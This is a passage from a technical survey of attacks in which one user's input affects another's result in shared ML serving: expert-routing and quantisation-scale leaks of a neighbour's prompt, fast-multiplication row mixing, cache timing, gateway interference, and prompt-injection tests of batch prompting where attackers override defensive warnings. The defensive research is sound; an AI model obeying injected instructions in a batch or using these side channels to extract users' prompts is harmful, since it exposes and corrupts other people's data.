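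The attacker started with random tokens, repeatedly replaced some of them, and kept the changes that made "2" less likely relative to "1". At the start, one expert held 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. After 60 steps, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, displacing the victim's, and "1" became the most likely answer. The full search ran for 1,000 steps, and the model had to process the batch again at each step.

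The attacker didn't need the model's weights, but needed its output probabilities for the victim's prompt. An outsider who can't see the victim's results would have to know or guess the prompt and submit it themselves. Hayes and colleagues also batched the same inputs with two other arithmetic prompts, and the answer to one of them changed.

The attack worked only when the limit was tight, succeeding at 0.8 and 1.6 times the even share and failing at twice the even share or more. Because random search is a weak attack, those failures don't show that a limit of twice the even share is safe. In a separate test, with a limit of 20 and full access to the model, the researchers pushed six of the victim's 12 tokens out of a chosen expert in only 28 steps.

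Mixtral's standard implementation has no limit on expert capacity, and the attack by Hayes and colleagues failed against it, so they had to add a limit. They describe the work as a proof of concept in a toy setting. It shows that the mechanism works, but not that any live service was exposed.

### Reading a neighbour's prompt from a tie

Yona and colleagues used competition for places in each expert to read another user's prompt in the same batch. Their attack works on expert-choice routing, in which experts select tokens, rather than tokens selecting experts as usual. Each expert takes the tokens it scores highest across the batch, up to a fixed number, so whether it takes one user's token depends on everyone else's.

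The attacker first fills an expert's list with tokens that the expert scores highly, leaving only one place for either the victim's next token or the attacker's guess. If the two tokens differ, the expert normally scores one higher and takes it, whatever their order in the batch. If the guess is right and follows the same text as the victim's token, the scores are equal, and the software gives the place to whichever token comes first. The attacker runs the batch twice, swapping the order of the two inputs. If the guess gets the place only when it comes first, it is correct, and the attacker adds it to the known text and moves on to the next token.

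In the experiments, the secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled out letter by letter. The attack recovered 996 of the words completely, and 4,833 of the 4,838 letters. An attacker who already has a guess for the whole message can confirm it with two queries, while recovering an unknown message takes about 100 queries per letter.

Yona and colleagues simplified the task considerably. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral and replaced its router with an expert-choice router. They rounded values to five digits to produce exact ties, and they allowed only 27 possible tokens (the lowercase letters and the space), whereas Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000. If the number of queries grows in proportion to vocabulary size, as their analysis suggests, the attack would need about 120,000 queries per token instead of 100. An attacker could reduce this number by using a language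 model to try likely words first.

The number of layers is a bigger obstacle. To tell whether the guess got its place, the attacker has to use the model's final output to work out which experts processed it. With eight experts in each of two layers, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations to test on a local copy, although the researchers used a shortcut that skipped many of them. Each extra layer multiplies the number of combinations by 256. The attack also relied on how one version of PyTorch, a machine learning library, breaks ties on graphics processors. The same function behaves inconsistently on ordinary processors. Yona and colleagues say their attack is not currently feasible against real systems.

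### How current models choose experts

Neither attack works if each token goes to its own highest-scoring experts and no expert has a capacity limit, because this routing is row-local. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes choosing the top k experts for each token as the de facto strategy in modern language models. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) also treats it as the standard method in its tests of three open models in vLLM. The two 2024 attacks are therefore mainly of historical interest for ordinary language-model services. However, this evidence comes from research papers on open models, and an outsider can't check a company's routing rule if the company doesn't publish it.

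Capacity limits haven't disappeared, however. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes using them in language models to reduce delays, because the other experts have to wait for the most crowded one. Some versions drop the excess tokens, and others make more experts available to tokens. Limits are also typical in mixture-of-experts models for images. According to *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the limits in these models depend on the size of the batch, so a model can behave differently in a small test than in full-scale use.

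### Choosing experts for the whole batch

Researchers have also proposed newer routing methods that deliberately couple users by making the tokens in a batch share a smaller set of experts. Each token uses only a few experts, but different tokens use different ones, and the chip has to load the weights of every expert the batch needs. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens needed 62% of all experts, and a batch of 64 needed 95%. Sharing a smaller set could save much of that loading time.

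Abbasi and colleagues set a fixed budget of M experts for the batch. For each expert u, their method estimates how much the layer's output would change without it:

D_u = Σₜ wₜᵤ² · ‖E_u(zₜ)‖²

The sum covers the tokens in the batch that the router would send to expert u. The router gives expert u a weight of wₜᵤ for token t, and ‖E_u(zₜ)‖ is the length of the expert's output for that token, which the method predicts without running the expert. The chip loads the M experts with the highest totals. If one of a token's top-ranked experts isn't loaded, the router sends the token to the next-ranked expert that is.

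Suppose the budget is two experts, every output has length 1, and the victim's token gives expert 1 a weight of 0.6 and expert 2 a weight of 0.4. The token then adds 0.36 to expert 1's total and 0.16 to expert 2's.

| The neighbour's weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Experts loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for expert 1, 0.5 for expert 2 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
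| 0.7 for expert 3, 0.3 for expert 4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1 and 3 |

With the second neighbour, the victim's token uses expert 3 instead of expert 2. The experts have no limit on how many tokens they can process, so an assessor who checks only for capacity limits would miss this change.

*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) gives neighbours less influence. It guarantees each token a minimum number of its top-choice experts, whatever else is in the batch, then adds experts that the chip has already loaded for other tokens. Neighbours can change only the added experts, but these can still affect the answer, so the method doesn't isolate users.

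The savings give operators a reason to adopt such methods. In tests with batches of 16, Abbasi and colleagues report 22% to 60% higher throughput than ordinary routing, with average accuracy within 0.4 points. They wrote custom GPU software for this, and they don't show that any serving program uses the method by default. An operator who installs such a method should run the swap test again, because the change may not appear in the model file or its published description.

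### One number scale for the whole batch

Number scales are a more practical concern than capacity limits, because several widely used programs still share them across a batch. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Eight bits give only 256 codes, so the software needs a scale to convert between codes and ordinary numbers. It can fix the scale in advance from sample data, which is static quantisation, or calculate it from the numbers it is about to process, which is dynamic quantisation. If it calculates one scale from the whole batch, one user's input can change another user's result.

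Foerster and colleagues describe the calculation for 8-bit integers. The software finds the largest and smallest values in the batch and sets

scale = (max − min) / 255

It divides each value by the scale, adds an offset so that the smallest value gets a code near zero, and rounds to a whole number. To recover a value, it subtracts the offset and multiplies by the scale.

If all the values lie between −1 and 1, the scale is 2/255, or about 0.0078 per step. A value of 0.50 is 63.75 steps from zero, which the software rounds to 64 and later converts back to 0.502. If a neighbour widens the range to between −5 and 5, the steps become five times larger. The same 0.50 is now 12.75 steps from zero, which rounds to 13 and converts back to 0.510.

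| Original value | Stored as, with a range of −1 to 1 | Stored as, with a range of −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.502 | 0.510 |
| 0.30 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0 |

When inputs in a batch share a number scale, an attacker could spoil a neighbour's result by sending an input with extreme values, which would make the other inputs' numbers coarser. Foerster and colleagues instead studied how the attacker could learn about a victim's input. If that input sets the scale's range, it changes how the software rounds the attacker's numbers, which affects the attacker's output.

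A neighbour's values affect a scale only if they include the largest or smallest in the batch. But a deep network calculates a new scale in many layers, and the input with the largest value in one layer may have neither extreme in the next. Two different inputs are therefore unlikely to affect every layer in the same way, so the attacker's output can serve as a fingerprint of the neighbour's input.

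### Recovering text from the rounding

Foerster and colleagues tested the attack while a language model generates text. With a batch of two, each step contains one token from the attacker and one from the victim. The attacker tries possible tokens in the victim's place, starting with those the model considers most likely, until one reproduces the number they observed. Each recovered token makes the next easier to predict.

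The researchers tried to recover texts of up to 20 tokens. They made 100 attempts in each setting and stopped any that took longer than four hours. The accuracy figures cover only the attempts that finished.

| Model | Parameters | Source of the secret text | Attempts that finished | Tokens recovered correctly | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 1 million | Children's stories like its training data | 100 | 100.0% | 424 |
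| TinyStories | 1 million | Encyclopaedia articles | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories | 1 million | News | 8 | 100.0% | 7,489 |
| Pythia | 70 million | Encyclopaedia articles | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | Encyclopaedia articles | 88 | 100.0% | 985 |

The 99.6% to 100% result excludes 196 of the 500 attempts, which timed out. Most of those used the children's-story model on text unlike its training data, so it suggested poor guesses. The rounding may still have contained enough information to identify the text in the attempts that timed out, but the search took too long. For the two general-purpose models, at least 88% of attempts finished. A blind search through the vocabulary would take about 25,000 guesses per token.

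These models are much smaller than those that commercial services use, and each guess would take more computation on a larger model. A batch of two also favours the attacker. Foerster and colleagues argue that an attacker could fill all the other places in a larger batch with copies of one input, but by the placement arithmetic this would rarely happen by chance. With more customers in the batch, the victim would set the range less often, and the attacker would also have to account for the other customers' tokens.

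The texts in these experiments had nothing before them, but in a real service the model's answer follows a customer's prompt. The model's internal values for each word of the answer depend on that prompt, so an attacker who didn't know it couldn't reproduce them accurately on a local copy. The results are most relevant when the attacker knows how the conversation began, for example because every customer of an application gets the same opening instructions and the victim has added little to them.

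### Identifying images

The same paper tested the attack on classifiers of handwritten digits. The attacker had 10,000 candidate images and saw the classifier's full output for their own image. When the victim's image was among the candidates, the attack identified it in 58 of 60 trials. Both failures occurred with the smallest network and a randomly chosen attacker image.

If the victim's image wasn't among the candidates, the attacker tried to infer its digit from the candidate with the most similar effect. This worked in 16%, 14% and 10% of trials for three networks of increasing depth. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and with only 50 trials per network, none of these results is clearly better than chance.

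The scales did contain information about the digit. In the deepest network, more than half of the ten images with scales most similar to a given image's showed the same digit. But an attacker sees only the scales' effect on the final output, and the researchers suspect that too much of the information is lost by then. This evidence suggests that a shared scale lets an attacker confirm a suspected input much more easily than learn about an unfamiliar one.

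### Noise in a live service

The live service mentioned earlier returned varying log probabilities, which would make exact matching difficult. Foerster and colleagues suggest that different requests may have run on different hardware or software, and that the provider may have adjusted how it chose words. They didn't attempt the attack on the service. An attacker would have to either accept looser matches, which would produce more false matches, or average many measurements of the same step.

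An operator shouldn't rely on this noise for protection. Some of it may come from rounding that varies with batch size, and batch-invariant software removes that variation. An operator who installs such software to make answers repeatable but keeps a shared number scale could make the attack easier.

### Which programs share a scale

The table below shows the settings that Foerster and colleagues identified in April 2026. "Default" means that a user who turns on that type of quantisation gets this scale, not that the program quantises every model.

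| Program | Setting | Format | Scale for activations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Online FP8 quantisation | 8-bit floating point | One for the whole batch | Default |
| SGLang | TorchAO, "per tensor" option | 8-bit floating point | One for the whole batch | Optional |
| ONNX Runtime | Dynamic quantisation function | 8-bit integers | One for the whole batch | Default |
| PyTorch | Quantisation observers | 8-bit floating point or integers | One for the whole batch | Default |
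| vLLM | Models prepared with LLM Compressor | 8-bit floating point or integers | One per token | Default |
| SGLang | TorchAO, "per row" option | 8-bit floating point | One per token | Optional |
| SGLang | TorchAO 8-bit integers, and its own 8-bit modes | 8-bit floating point or integers | One per token | Default |
| DeepSpeed | ZeroQuant | 8-bit integers | One per token | Default |

Newer releases may have different defaults, so an operator should check the version they run. A swap test with a neighbour that has unusually large internal values can confirm which kind of scale the program uses. vLLM and SGLang each appear in both halves of the table, so the program's name alone doesn't establish whether a service is affected.

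ONNX Runtime's function is closely related to the operation behind every leak in the survey of 1,680 model files. The table comes from the researchers' review of the programs. The text recovery experiments used small models on Intel processors, so they don't measure how much text an attacker could recover from a vLLM server that uses floating-point numbers. The 255-step formula doesn't apply exactly to these numbers, but a scale shared by the batch still affects how the software rounds each person's data.

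### Why one scale per token works

The channel closes if the software calculates each token's scale from that token's own row, which makes the operation row-local. In the example, the attacker's values lie between −1 and 1, so their scale stays at 2/255 and 0.50 always becomes 0.502, even if a neighbour's row runs from −5 to 5.

Giving each token its own scale usually has little downside. It preserves more detail, because one token with large values no longer reduces the precision of the others. Foerster and colleagues say it can also be faster on graphics processors. Finding the extremes of a whole batch makes separate parts of the chip wait for one another, whereas each token's extremes can be found independently. This is why most language-model programs already use one scale per token for 8-bit integers.

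Static quantisation removes the channel too, since its scale is set from sample data and doesn't change with the batch. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM uses fixed scales in its standard 8-bit modes. A fixed scale fits unusual inputs less well, so the model may be less accurate on them.

### Saving work by adding rows together

Fast matrix multiplication can make one user's result depend on another's input even when every token has its own scale. The best-known method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, splits each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Using the method again for each of those block multiplications takes 49 smaller multiplications instead of 64. The method needs fewer multiplications because it multiplies sums of blocks, some of which add one user's numbers to another's, and then cancels the unwanted terms.

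Take the smallest case, where each block is a single number. Suppose the victim's row is (a₁, a₂), the neighbour's row is (c₁, c₂), and every weight is 1. The victim's correct output is a₁ + a₂. For these weights, Strassen's method calculates it as

2(a₁ + c₂) − (a₁ + a₂) + 2(a₂ − c₂)

The neighbour's c₂ appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels if the arithmetic is exact. Suppose the chip rounds each sum in brackets to two significant digits, and the victim's row is (1.3, 2.4). The correct output is 3.7.

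| The neighbour's c₂ | a₁ + c₂, rounded | a₂ − c₂, rounded | The victim's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 11 | −7.6 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 21 | −18 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 200 | −200 | −3.7 |

Rounding removes part of the victim's numbers from the sums, and the amount removed depends on the neighbour. In the last row, rounding removes them entirely. Real 8-bit formats differ in detail but can fail in the same way. The attention mask that separates conversations doesn't prevent this, because the mixing happens in the layers that multiply by weights.

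Xie and colleagues proved that if no single multiplication carries a later row into an earlier row's result, the method needs as many multiplications as the ordinary one. A fast method therefore has to mix rows, and it can isolate users only if the mixed terms cancel exactly.

### The swap tests of September 2026

Xie and colleagues built several 8-bit versions of these fast methods. Using Strassen's method twice without further adjustment cut a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on science questions from 34.6% to 18.8%. Two repaired versions, which changed both the algorithm and how it rounded the sums, brought accuracy back to 35.4% and 32.9%, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would probably have accepted them.

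The researchers then ran the swap test on complete answers to 164 general-knowledge questions, with 768 tokens of unrelated text as the neighbour.

| Multiplication method | Origin | Model | Answers that changed | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, one level of a fast method | The researchers' own | Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2% | 4.3% |
| Repaired, two levels | The researchers' own | Qwen2.5-14B | 51.8% | 6.7% |
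| Repaired, one level | The researchers' own | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 4.3% |
| Repaired, two levels | The researchers' own | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1% | 9.8% |
| FalconGEMM, standard variant | Released software | Qwen2.5-14B | 43.9% | 5.5% |
| FalconGEMM, fused variant | Released software | Qwen2.5-14B | 39.6% | 7.9% |
| 16-bit model and ordinary 8-bit multiplication | Row-local controls | Both | 0% | 0% |

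One question asked who had a baby at 100 in the Bible. The model answered "Sarah" with one neighbouring text and "Methuselah" with the other. Most changes replaced one wrong answer with another or only reworded the answer, so average accuracy barely changed. Longer answers are more likely to change because the text can diverge at each new token. With the two-level repaired version on Qwen2.5-14B, the first token changed for 45 questions and the complete answer for 85.

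Nobody chose the neighbouring texts to cause harm, so these rates show the effect of ordinary neighbours. An attacker who searched for a suitable text might do better, but the researchers didn't test that.

The researchers did test whether a request's results could disclose which text ran beside it. They ran each of 16 requests beside each of 32 candidate texts and recorded the request's five most likely next tokens, with log probabilities rounded to two decimal places. They then repeated the runs and tried to identify the neighbour by looking up the new results in the earlier records. This worked every time with the repaired versions and at least 99.4% of the time with FalconGEMM. The most likely token alone identified the neighbour in only about 5% of cases, compared with 3% by chance.

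As with the digit images, the attacker chooses from a list of known inputs. The test shows that, under repeatable conditions and with matching lengths, the attacker could tell which of several standard documents a neighbour had sent, but not that they could recover an unknown document.

### Released software and test versions

FalconGEMM is the clearest evidence that the problem goes beyond the researchers' own code, because they ran its 8-bit mode as its developers released it. They ran it in their own test program, so the result doesn't show how many services use it. They also tested SubCuber, another released set of fast multiplication programs, on random numbers. Changing the second half of the rows altered 41.9% of the output values in the first half, though the largest change was only 1.1% of the average size of those values. SubCuber couldn't run all the layers of the language model,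 so its effect on text is unknown.

Xie and colleagues also tested two models in SGLang and let the program form the batches itself. With their unrepaired 8-bit version of Strassen's method installed, changing the neighbour altered the target's log probabilities in all 112 comparisons for each model. The next 32 tokens changed in 79 comparisons for one model and 86 for the other. Nothing changed with SGLang's own 8-bit multiplication, so the experiment shows a danger in adding a fast method to SGLang but no fault in the standard program.

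### Cancelling exactly with integers

Xie and colleagues propose a fix that gives each token its own scale and converts its values to integers small enough to add without rounding. It then runs the fast method on these integers, so the neighbours' contributions cancel exactly, and applies each token's scale afterwards.

In the earlier example, a scale of 0.1 turns the victim's row of 1.3 and 2.4 into 13 and 24. If the neighbour's integer is 60, the calculation becomes

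2(13 + 60) − (13 + 24) + 2(24 − 60) = 146 − 37 − 72 = 37

Multiplying by 0.1 gives 3.7, the correct output. Any other integer in the allowed range gives the same result.

The range matters because the chip's 8-bit multipliers accept integers only up to 127. One level of Strassen's method adds at most two integers before multiplying, so the original integers can't exceed 63. Two levels add as many as four integers, which lowers the limit to 31. The researchers' certificate, a set of conditions that an engineer checks once for each configuration, also requires the running totals to fit in the available memory and each calculation to stay within a group of numbers that share a scale. If the conditions hold, the output matches ordinary integer multiplication bit for bit for every possible input, which is a much stronger guarantee than a swap test can give.

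A smaller range of integers makes each number less precise. The version the researchers ran in SGLang uses one level and compensates by transforming the activations before rounding them and choosing the integer weights more carefully. On four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, it increased prediction error less than SGLang's 8-bit floating-point mode did. In the swap test, which covered two models with 112 comparisons each, neither the log probabilities nor the text ever changed.

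The gain in speed is modest. On NVIDIA's H20 chip, throughput was 1.2% to 5.6% higher than with SGLang's 8-bit floating-point mode, but part of that difference could come from using integers. A comparison with ordinary multiplication of the same integers better isolates the effect of the fast method. In that comparison, the gain on two smaller models was 4.3% to 6.7% for work dominated by long prompts and 1.4% to 2.9% for chat and agent tasks. Repeated runs of the chat and agent tasks differed by up to 3.5%.

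On NVIDIA's H100, an earlier version of the fast method typically took 32% longer than ordinary integer multiplication. The two methods produce identical outputs, so an operator with that chip would do better to use ordinary multiplication.

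## What the cases share, and where the class ends

In all the systems examined so far, one party's input can affect another's result, but not every such effect is a batch-coupled vulnerability. A finding belongs to the class if four conditions hold:

1. A computation reads samples from several parties, or stored values that their samples have changed.
2. Those parties do not trust one another.
3. An attacker can place a sample in the computation or arrange which samples enter it.
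4. One party's sample changes another's result in a way that does harm or that the attacker can observe.

Sorting the operations and running the swap test show whether condition 1 holds. Condition 2 depends on who owns the inputs, and condition 3 on who shares a batch and how often. Testing condition 4 usually requires an experiment on the deployed system.

A finding that fails one condition may still matter. A hospital that adapts a classifier to scans from sources it trusts fails condition 2, but it still has a reliability problem if one scan changes the diagnosis for another. The 269 leaking model files in the survey by Küchler and colleagues meet condition 1, but nobody has shown that an attacker could use those leaks. An operator should treat such leaks as unresolved, because a better attack could still satisfy condition 4.

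The four conditions exclude a similar-looking attack in which a server reconstructs photographs from a single phone's update. This exposes the owner's data, but there is no coupling because only one person's data is involved. All four conditions do hold if the server gets around secure aggregation by grouping that phone with clients it controls, because it is then arranging the contributions to a shared sum.

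### The four settings compared

| Setting | What the parties share | How long the influence lasts | Main harm | Attacker's share in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time adaptation within one batch | Batch statistics, and sometimes parameters updated before prediction | Until the batch ends, unless the system keeps the changes | Wrong labels | Often 5% to 20% for an insider, and half in the main tests of an outsider's attack |
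| Continual adaptation and online learning | Stored statistics and parameters | Until later inputs or a reset undo the change | Lower accuracy, sometimes after a delay | No place in the victim's batch, but often 10% to 50% of the stream |
| Federated learning | One model that every client's update changes | As long as the shared model keeps the change | Lower accuracy, backdoors, disclosure of clients' data | One client in an undefended round, but 5% to 20% of all clients in many tests |
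| Serving a fixed model | Places at an expert, a number scale, or sums of different users' rows | The steps both requests share, though a changed word stays in the answer | Changed answers, disclosure of a neighbour's input | One of two places for a shared scale, seven of eight for a full expert |

The shares in the last column come from attackers with different knowledge and goals, so they can't be used to rank the settings by danger. How long the influence lasts is a better guide to what an operator should check first. The operator of a fixed model needs to know how often strangers' inputs are batched together, but for an online learner it matters much more how quickly the effect of past inputs fades.

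### Removable faults and intended influence

An operator also needs to know whether the system could still do its job if each person's result depended only on their own input. A language model that uses one number scale for the whole batch could still do its job if each token had its own scale, so the coupling is a fault that the operator can remove.

Federated learning can't remove one client's influence on the others, because its purpose is to let each client's data improve the model that everyone uses. An operator can limit how much one client changes the model, but a limit of zero would end the collaboration. Test-time adaptation is an intermediate case because it needs a group of inputs, but they can all come from one customer. A service with enough traffic from each customer could therefore adapt a separate copy of the model for each.

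Some coupling exists only to save money, as when a batch shares a small set of experts. The model would give good answers without it, but would cost more to run. The operator has to decide how much to let one customer's inputs affect another's results in exchange for the saving.

### Batch prompting

An application can also combine users' inputs before they reach the model. In batch prompting, it joins several questions into one prompt, after a shared set of examples or a shared document, and the model answers them in order. The model processes the shared part only once, which lowers the cost of each answer. But every question is part of the model's input when it answers the others, so one user can write an instruction that applies to everyone.

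Yue and Yao built a benchmark, BatchSafeBench, to measure this in *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025). They grouped 200 mathematics questions and 200 reading questions into separate batches of five, and added an attack instruction to one randomly chosen question in each batch. Of the 150 instructions, 50 add content to every answer, such as an advertisement or a link to a fraudulent website. The other 100 corrupt the answers, half of them written for mathematics and half for reading. Pairing each of the 80 batches with the 100 instructions that suit it gave 8,000 test cases.

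The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over both tasks and both kinds of instruction. In the middle column, the prompt also included a warning to treat each question independently. In the last column, the attacker told the model to ignore that warning.

| Model | No defence | With a warning | With a warning the attacker tries to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
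| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 cases) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

Instructions to corrupt the answers cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the mathematics questions from 92.0% to 24.6%. Doubling the batch from five questions to ten lowered the attack's success rate by about four percentage points for the two smallest models and hardly at all for most of the others, so an attacker with a tenth of the batch was nearly as effective as one with a fifth. A written instruction can apply to any number of questions, whereas averaging weakens an attacker as the batch grows. The instruction's position mattered more than the batch size, and it worked best in the first question.

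The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Yue and Yao tested no deployed service, so these rates don't measure today's risk. The large difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models shows that the result depends on how a model handles conflicting instructions. Yue and Yao used GPT-4o to judge whether each attack succeeded and checked the judgements by hand.

A simple classifier, trained to detect attacked batches from the model's internal values, was right 91% to 95% of the time on attack instructions it had not seen in training. That may not be accurate enough for a service that attackers rarely target. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary batches and one batch in 1,000 were malicious, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

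Batch prompting meets all four conditions if the questions come from strangers. An assessor could easily miss it because the server receives one prompt from one account. The Batch Isolation Checker would give every token in that prompt the same owner and pass the model. The assessor has to run the swap test on the application, replacing one user's question and checking whether the answers to the other users' questions change. Sending each question separately removes the coupling, and the server can still cache the shared part of the prompt to avoid rereading it.

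### Shared-cache timing

A server that has processed a text can store the intermediate results in a cache and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. The answer is the same either way, apart from rounding, but it starts sooner when the results are cached. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess and use the delay to judge whether someone else has recently sent the same text.

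*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured what affects the difference in delay. The difference grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster chips. It disappeared as the server became busier, because waiting for other requests took longer than the work the cache saved. The paper's defence therefore turns on only when the delays are easy to distinguish. It lets customers share stored text at first, then restricts text that a second customer has reused.

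*Where the Savings Go* shows that an attacker can learn from their other requests what the guess itself no longer reveals. The server processes waiting requests in order, so when it skips work for one request, it gets to the ones behind it sooner. On an idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

The paper measures success by how much more often the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache than when it isn't, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the server at a quarter to half of its capacity, an attacker using the delay of the guess itself scored at most 0.19 for texts of 1,024 tokens. An attacker using short requests sent just before and after the guess scored at least 0.98. This second method also scored about 0.98 against CacheSolidarity, which the researchers kept on throughout because the public code lacked the part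 that activates it. Heavy traffic hides only one of the signals, so an operator shouldn't count on it for protection.

The paper also proves that a cache can't give customers a benefit from each other's text without revealing something. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text, and an attacker's score for any one of them is at most ε. If the service caps delays at R, a customer who sends the same text can gain on average at most

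R · k · ε

With a cap of one second, a saving of 300 milliseconds requires ε to be at least 0.3 if there is one other account, but ε could be as low as 0.03 if there are ten. The formula thus allows more sharing of text that many customers use, such as a common template, than of text that only one has sent. It applies to customers within ordinary rate limits and doesn't guarantee that any real system achieves the bound.

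Cache timing meets the four conditions only if the output includes the time of delivery. A swap test that compares words or probabilities would not detect it. The victim and the attacker also don't need to share a batch, since providers keep cached text for five minutes to 24 hours. Cache timing is therefore best treated as a borderline member of the class, and anyone claiming isolation should say whether the claim covers timing.

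### Gateway interference

A gateway is a program that receives requests from many customers and passes them to a pool of model servers. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) showed that one customer of a gateway could disrupt another's service even though each had a separate quota. The gateway studied, LiteLLM, temporarily stops using a server that has returned certain errors, and it keeps one record of these pauses for all customers.

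Their attacker could cause a pause without reaching a server. LiteLLM rejects requests from a customer who has exceeded their quota, but if a rejected request names a particular server, LiteLLM records the failure against that server. Two such requests, one naming each main server, sent the victim's traffic to a backup. The attacker has to know the servers' internal identifiers, which the researchers supplied.

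An attacker can also overload the servers while staying within their quota. The gateway's pause may then last longer than the overload. In one run, the servers were accepting direct requests again after 3, 6 and 9 seconds, but the gateway was still refusing the victim's requests because its pause lasted 15 seconds. A victim without a suitable backup loses service, and one whose backup is in another region may have their data processed where their own rules forbid it.

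In five pairs of runs, the gateway sent 54 of the victim's 60 requests to the backup after the main servers had recovered. When the researchers kept a separate record of overload errors for each customer, the gateway sent none of the victim's requests to the backup. But each customer then had to discover a real overload independently, and with 64 customers, the median number of requests reaching overloaded servers rose from 15 to 209. All the tests ran on the researchers' own equipment, so they don't show how often this happens in live services.

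This case falls outside the class because it fails condition 1. The shared record contains an error status and nothing calculated from anyone's text, and the model may never process the attacker's request. Ordinary server software fails to isolate customers here, so checking only the model would not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues still offer a useful rule for when sharing is legitimate. One customer's failed request should affect another only if the cause applies to both, as when a server has broken down.

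### Is this one class?

The best argument for treating these cases as a single class is that the same definition and test apply in every setting. The swap test can detect a shared number scale, a poisoned running average and an instruction hidden in a batch prompt. Even the cache study uses a swap test, with arrival times added, when it compares a victim who sends one text with a victim who sends another of the same length. The repairs are also similar. Operators can process people's inputs separately, limit what each person contributes, or discard what the system has stored.

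Researchers have begun to treat part of this work as one subject. Foerster and colleagues discuss "batch-based privacy attacks" as a group that includes attacks on expert routing, architectural backdoors, cache timing and the recovery of images from averaged gradients. Küchler and colleagues present their backdoors as a stronger and more general version of the leaks in expert routing. But these papers support a narrower class than the one the four conditions define. Neither paper lists test-time adaptation among the related attacks, and Küchler and colleagues exclude timing from their scope.

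The main argument against treating these cases as a single class is that older fields already explain much of this behaviour. Research on poisoning shows how many malicious updates a median withstands, and the cache study takes its definition of security from research on side channels. Neither depends on the idea of a batch. The attackers also have little in common, since one has planted a backdoor and needs a single request, while another needs half of the batch. Calling both attacks batch-coupled doesn't help an operator judge how likely either one is.

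The four conditions are also so broad that the class would include most machine learning on data from the public. For example, a company that trains a language model on public web pages meets all four. It combines text from authors who don't trust one another, anyone can publish a page, and a malicious page could harm the model's users.

Limiting the class to same-batch influence would solve that problem, but it would cover only part of some attacks. A malicious image sent to a continually adapting model can spoil the results for its own batch and then for later ones. It is better to treat same-batch influence as the core of the class and to use poisoning research for effects that persist into later batches. The shared definition is most useful for finding coupling. An assessor still needs evidence about the particular kind of system to estimate the risk.

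### How the official taxonomies classify these cases

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index of attack types has no entry for batches or for isolation between users. Based on the entry names, an assessor could file the cases as follows.

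| Case | Closest entries in the NIST index |
|---|---|
| Malicious images in an adapting batch | Evasion, or targeted poisoning |
| Malicious inputs to an online learner | Data poisoning, or targeted poisoning |
| Malicious client updates | Model poisoning |
| Images recovered from gradients | Reconstruction |
| A model file with a planted backdoor | Model poisoning, under supply chain attacks |
| A neighbour's text recovered through a number scale | Leaking information from user interactions |
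| An instruction hidden in a batch prompt | Prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection |
| Requests that a neighbour delays | Energy-latency, listed only for predictive AI |

The case in the first row is an awkward fit because the malicious images arrive while the system is in use, as in evasion, but work by changing the model, as in poisoning, and the victim's own image stays untouched. The index does separate violations of integrity (wrong results), privacy (disclosure) and availability (lost service). In June 2025, NIST announced an error on the page where Vassilev and colleagues' index begins, so anyone who cites an entry's number should check for a correction.

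MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US non-profit's regularly updated catalogue, groups attacks into tactics according to what the attacker is trying to do at each stage. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics. The Impact tactic covers manipulating or interrupting an AI system, so it fits both wrong results and lost service. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party summary, lists the techniques "Erode AI Model Integrity" and "Denial of AI Service", whose names match these two outcomes.

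Disclosure between customers is harder to classify. MITRE defines the Exfiltration tactic as stealing AI artifacts or other information about the AI system, and another customer's prompt is not clearly either. An older copy of the catalogue at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a technique for extracting information through a model's public interface. That technique targets private training data and the model itself, whereas an attacker in a shared batch wants what another customer is sending now. An assessor who files such a leak under either scheme should therefore record whose inputs shared the computation and which operation mixed them, since an engineer will need both facts to fix it.

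## Choosing a repair and checking that it works

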